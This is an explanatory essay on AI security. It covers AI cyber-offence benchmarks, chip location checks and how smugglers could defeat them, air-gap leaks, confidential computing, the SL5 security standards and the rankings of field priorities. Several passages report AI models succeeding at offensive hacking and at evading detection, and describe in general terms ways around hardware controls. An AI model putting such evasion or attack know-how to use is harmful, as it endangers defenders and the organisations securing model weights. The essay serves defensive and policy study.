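
| Skill | Share solved | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Writing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% | 1 of 16 |

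Rodriguez and colleagues took this as a sign that other tests neglect evasion, where AI shows real promise. The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. One more success would have doubled the score for exploiting flaws, and the team itself suggested that the evasion tasks were easier because they needed fewer long strings of perfect commands. The team also inferred possible savings from success rates, without measuring what an attack would cost with and without the model.

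Still, the economic argument has held up better than the reassuring result. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, says AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers. This is a problem for RAND's scale, which sorts attackers by staff, time and money. If one person with a model can do the work of ten, a company prepared for lone hackers is less safe than its security level implies. AI helps less with attacks that need a bribe or a planted employee.

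The models improved quickly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a notable jump with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and then the release on 7 April of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found further progress on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

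Sceptics suspected that the claims about Mythos' cyber capabilities were marketing, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests. The most careful answer is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that put the two level had used an early version of Mythos, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

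The index mostly measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On one of the Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once. On a test of complete attacks run by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero.

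Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as in an average period of 2025. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so the organisations were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the maintainers already had.

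Curl is an unusually hard case because other AI tools had already searched it for flaws. For most software, the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them may matter less than it seems. A model that can build a working attack can also prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking many false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster, as Clinton had predicted.

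### Chips, data centres and location checks

Tim Fist's subject was AI hardware. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, and confidential computing depends on how the chips are designed. Aschenbrenner wanted close scrutiny of the whole supply chain for such hardware, and the same protection for data centres that serve customers as for those that train models. He also warned that side channels regularly defeat hardware encryption.

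Specialised chips also matter to governments because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them, whereas software is easy to copy and research is hard to see. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written a month after the forum, Belfield (2025) proposes a system of regulation based on this. Companies planning to use a great deal of computing power would have to assess risks and get approval in advance, data centres would report how customers used them, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor national rules.

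*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Fist, Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed building controls into AI chips. They argued that such controls would allow more precise rules than a ban on exports to a whole country, and that many chips already contained much of the necessary technology.

A location check is one of the simpler controls. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, nearly 4,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away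 by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

The method has several weaknesses:

- A smuggler who extracts the key from a chip can put it in another device near the server and let that device answer.
- A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer at all, so inspectors would still have to find out why.
- Slow or roundabout connections make honest chips look far away, which forces the authorities to run many servers or accept a rough answer.
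- A chip in a permitted country may be working for a customer in a forbidden one, who rents it over the internet.

Location checks are better at exposing large-scale chip smuggling than at stopping a thief who already has a model's weights. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a state that stole one could run it on chips it had bought legally.

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips for export, and obliged sellers to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. It did not use location checks to determine who was renting a chip's computing power.

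## The recorded Paris talks and the security of AI companies since

Six months after the Las Vegas forum, several of the same people met again in Paris, and this time there are recordings. FAR.AI and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund ran the Paris AI Security Forum at the Pavillon Royal on Sunday 9 February 2025. About 200 people came, though the AI Security Forum had planned for 150. FAR.AI's account, *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), directs readers to its YouTube channel for full recordings, and FAR.AI also posted transcripts of some talks on its website. The talks show how the speakers' arguments had developed by February 2025, but they are not a record of what anyone said in Las Vegas.

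FAR.AI's event page, also titled *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, lists 16 sessions but not the talk by Jacob Lagerros, one of the organisers, so the published set may have at least one gap. According to FAR.AI, he described how data might leak from a computer with no network connection, for example through deliberate changes in its power use or memory accesses that make it transmit radio signals. Such leaks are a problem for SL5, which relies on isolated networks.

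### Nevo and Lahav on the state of the field

The closest link to the 2024 programme is the keynote by Nevo (2025), *The AI Security Landscape*, which he again shared with Dan Lahav. Lahav began by saying that "you can't be safe if you're not secure", because a thief can strip out a model's safety training. This is right about safeguards stored in the weights, but a secure company isn't necessarily a safe one, because customers can misuse a model through the ordinary service.

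People from the intelligence community had told the two speakers' team that China directly employs more than 100,000 hackers, not counting private ones. The figure is second-hand, but it makes RAND's estimates easier to believe, because a hundred standard state operations with 100 people each would occupy only a tenth of that workforce. Nevo added that Chinese law obliges anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found software flaws to the government, which then uses them in its own hacking. This gives the government more flaws than any single organisation could find by itself.

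Nevo illustrated how far ahead states can be with the example of radiation that computers give off. In 1985 a researcher named van Eck published a way to read information from it. Many states had been doing this since the Second World War, so for about four decades they could collect secrets in a way that nobody else knew to guard against. Nevo inferred that states probably have comparable methods today. That seems reasonable, though one famous past case doesn't show how many such methods exist now or whether they would work against a modern data centre.

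Cheaper attacks are already a serious threat. Nevo said anyone can spend $180 on a USB cable that takes over the computer it is plugged into and communicates by radio, so isolating the network doesn't stop it. Lahav pointed out that even Microsoft, Google and the NSA had suffered serious breaches or leaks. Some leading AI developers are essentially startups, and they want the whole world to be able to use their product over the internet.

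Nevo also argued that the RAND report's warnings were coming true, with two examples from the previous weeks. OpenAI claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation to build its famous model. Meta disclosed a critical flaw in Llama Stack, its software for running AI applications, that let outsiders run malicious code on the server where the weights were stored. The first example is an accusation against a competitor and the second is a flaw that somebody could have exploited, so neither is a known theft of weights. Guarding files also does little against distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers, which the company sells.

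Lahav said the field was so new that a search for "AI security" on Wikipedia suggested airport security. He wanted a broad definition covering everything where AI and security meet, and said it had four parts. Three are clear from what he said: protecting AI systems, using AI for attack and defence, and foundational work such as strategy and advocacy. The fourth is probably attracting money and talent, which he mentioned last.

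### The list of priorities

The two speakers were also preparing a list, called North Star, of the field's most important projects for the next five years. Lahav said they had collected many ideas at a workshop at an earlier forum. He did not name the event, but the workshop was probably "Help Prioritize Gaps and Opportunities in the AI Security Field", the session that the AI Security Forum listed for them in Las Vegas in 2024. If so, the 2024 workshop took place and fed into later work.

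Lahav hoped to show a much more complete version by the next forum, but it seems to have taken until July 2026, when he, Nevo and ten others published *AI Security Priorities*. This is very likely North Star under another name, since the authors, the purpose and the use of expert interviews all match. Any contribution from Las Vegas is hard to trace. The paper credits five scoping interviews for its preliminary list of 60 projects, and a separate workshop of 14 invited experts then added to the list and scored it.

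The experts rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The authors converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counted ten times as much as the next one down. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted how many groups were already working on each project. The authors then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

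The last term divides the credit equally between the existing efforts and one new one. Some of the results:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Security audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Public hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

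The exact order means little, because the top ten lie within 11.7 points of each other in importance, and a single expert changing a rating from 4 to 5 would add 6.4 points to a project that all 14 had rated. The contrast between the two columns is more robust. A public hub is cheap and would help with the problem Lahav had joked about, but the experts thought it mattered far less than the hardware that might stop a state. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws the same contrast, and adds that no single actor can take on all the most important projects.

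Irregular, Lahav's company, also has a commercial interest in some of the recommendations, because it sells red-teaming and audits and the agenda recommends more of both. The agenda discloses this, and RAND gave the disclosure to its independent reviewers before they started.

In Paris, Lahav had given two examples of likely priorities: working out what SL3, SL4 and SL5 would cost, and setting red lines for AI hacking abilities. Neither has its own heading among the agenda's 18 priorities. The lack of a heading for costs is a loss, since the 2024 report had no cost estimates and Lahav said many labs were worried about the expense.

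The project with the highest importance score would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure, which the 2024 report did not include. Adversaries may currently expect few consequences. Deterrence could be much cheaper than rebuilding data centres, but a government can only punish a theft that it notices. According to the agenda, the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public.

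### When a model's abilities should trigger tighter security

RAND's levels don't specify when a company should move from one to the next. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) explained how companies were trying to decide. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on their safety policies.

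Under such a policy, a company names in advance the abilities it is not ready to handle and the protection each one requires. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the company would need reliable refusals and enough security to prevent theft of the weights. A model that could automate AI research might require security against states, because nobody could be confident about which other abilities would follow. If the protection isn't ready, the company stops making its models more capable until it is.

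Painter thought this avoided the argument about how fast AI will progress. People who think dangerous abilities are far off have little reason to object, because the rule requires nothing until those abilities appear. He had also seen it change how companies behave. Leaders who might have treated security as good publicity realised that security requirements could one day delay their next model, and they hired more security staff. By then, as many as 20 companies had signed the commitments from the AI summit in Seoul to write such policies, and the RAND report had strongly influenced the security requirements in many of those policies.

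The policies need tests that can show what a model is unable to do, and Painter said such tests were becoming harder to make. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that would take an expert eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He also wanted more outsiders to check the companies' own tests, and cited a colleague's work on OpenAI's tests for biological weapons. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might take a small company's entire staff of 30 away from research.

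He thought companies would very likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a competitor had done so. As he remembered it, Google's new framework already made its commitments depend on what others did. Painter preferred that companies admit this openly rather than pretend everything was under control, since governments could then step in and impose the same rule on everyone. When a British official asked what he would want a government to do, he mentioned legislation or emergency action but had no specific proposal.

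Timing is also a problem. If SL5 takes five years to build, a company that starts when a test detects the dangerous ability will be years late. The policies are supposed to work as a roadmap so that companies prepare in advance, but doing so means relying on a forecast, which brings back much of the disagreement that Painter hoped to avoid.

### Shielding data while chips process it

Confidential computing, the hardest of RAND's eight urgent measures, protects data while a computer is working on it. Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, described a "trusted execution environment", a protected area whose contents the hardware decrypts only inside the chip. Other programs, the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read or alter those contents. Bursell runs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation.

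A customer who doesn't trust the machine's owner can't take the owner's word that the protection is on. Bursell spent most of his talk on attestation, which provides the proof:

1. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything in the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that others can trace to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia.
3. A separate service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
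4. If both are right, the customer knows which program is running and that genuine hardware is protecting it.

A developer can link these certificates in a chain. One from training would identify the data and the training program, and a second would show that nobody had altered the finished model since. A user could then trace an answer back to the original data.

In attestation, a correct fingerprint shows that the expected program is running, but the program may still have a flaw, and an employee with permission to export the weights can still do so. When an audience member asked about models too large for a single chip, Bursell said industry groups were still developing standards to let several protected chips trust one another.

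A year later the hardware still fell short of what SL5 needs. According to Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial chips were not designed to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. Chipmakers need years to add such protections, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

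In May 2026, FAR.AI co-hosted a workshop for over 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists confidential computing among the methods they discussed.

### The later forums

In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) thank participants in the Paris meeting for early feedback that shaped the workshop behind the report. The three were scheduled to discuss the report in Las Vegas on 7 August 2025, at the AI Security Forum run by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund with ERA. The programme was much larger than in 2024, and the forum had added hardware verification, supply chains and the risk of AI systems as insiders to its themes.

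The series also moved closer to government. About 150 people attended the first Washington forum in 2025, and speakers included members of Congress and senior officials, according to the AI Security Forum (2026). One of its three workshops was about securing model weights. The organisers announced a second Washington forum for 18 June 2026, with more emphasis on sharing threat intelligence. They also announced sessions for a forum in Tel Aviv. No announcement of a Las Vegas forum in August 2026 has been found.

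### Company security since 2024

Jason Clinton's 2025 talk in Las Vegas, "The Path to ASL-3 at Anthropic", was about how the company had reached the third level of its own scale. Anthropic had put ASL-3 into effect that May, when it released Claude Opus 4. The security measures included a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which its engineer Keri Warr had argued for a year earlier. Anthropic designed the measures to stop criminals and other non-state groups, and excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. ASL-3 therefore addressed much of what RAND had considered urgent in 2024, but not the attackers that most worried the forum's organisers.

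Progress across the industry seemed slow. In July 2024 Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ten months later Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* that most were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. Both are informal guesses, since companies do not publish their levels.

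Work on SL5 has grown faster. Thiergart's group had about 40 people in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical track alone had 100. She had said that US security clearances were too slow for AI companies and that many of their important engineers were not US citizens. The group's draft standard therefore includes a private substitute for clearances, with five tiers. Vetting and monitoring become stricter as employees get closer to the weights, and only the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. The draft also requires two people to approve critical operations and allows only tested and signed code to run near the weights.

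The timetable is a bigger concern. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. They aim to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably come too late on the current path. US government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still a draft open for public comment in September 2026.

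In a July interview, RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said that models able to break into a whole business network without a skilled human could spread within a year. That would put pressure on defences against criminals as well as those against states.

The clearest confirmed theft still involves an insider. In 2026 a US court found a former Google engineer guilty of economic espionage and stealing confidential AI technology, according to a Justice Department announcement cited in *AI Security Priorities*. *AI Security Priorities* also says its experts consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. Their testimony is useful because they are likely to know, but it doesn't show how often the attackers succeeded.

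### Whether guarding weights still matters when open models are close behind

If open models are only months behind the best closed ones, someone who steals a closed model gains only a few months over waiting to download a similar one for free. Spending tens of billions of dollars on SL5 facilities to protect such a short lead may look like poor value, especially if competitors can narrow the gap further through distillation.

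Thiergart responded to this objection in *Security* by pointing to the risk of sabotage. She argued that once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, two evenly matched countries have strong reasons to damage each other's models. The victim might need days or months to recover, and by then it might be too far behind to catch up. Covert sabotage could be worse, because a company might waste a lot of computing power before noticing it. Even if China had caught up, other states with capable hackers would still have reasons to attack.

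This is a good argument for security, but only partly an argument for keeping weights secret. Isolated networks, signed code and careful vetting help against both sabotage and theft, but a cap on outgoing data does little against an intruder who wants to corrupt a model rather than steal it. If open models are close behind, companies should worry more about tampering, relative to theft, than RAND did in its 2024 report, which left sabotage out. The SL5 draft already covers both theft and sabotage.

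A delay of a few months can also be valuable. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, which would have ended immediately if someone had stolen the model. The delay would matter more for a model that could automate AI research, the kind whose theft Aschenbrenner feared. The objection is much stronger for a model that mainly writes emails and summaries, where SL5 would be hard to justify.
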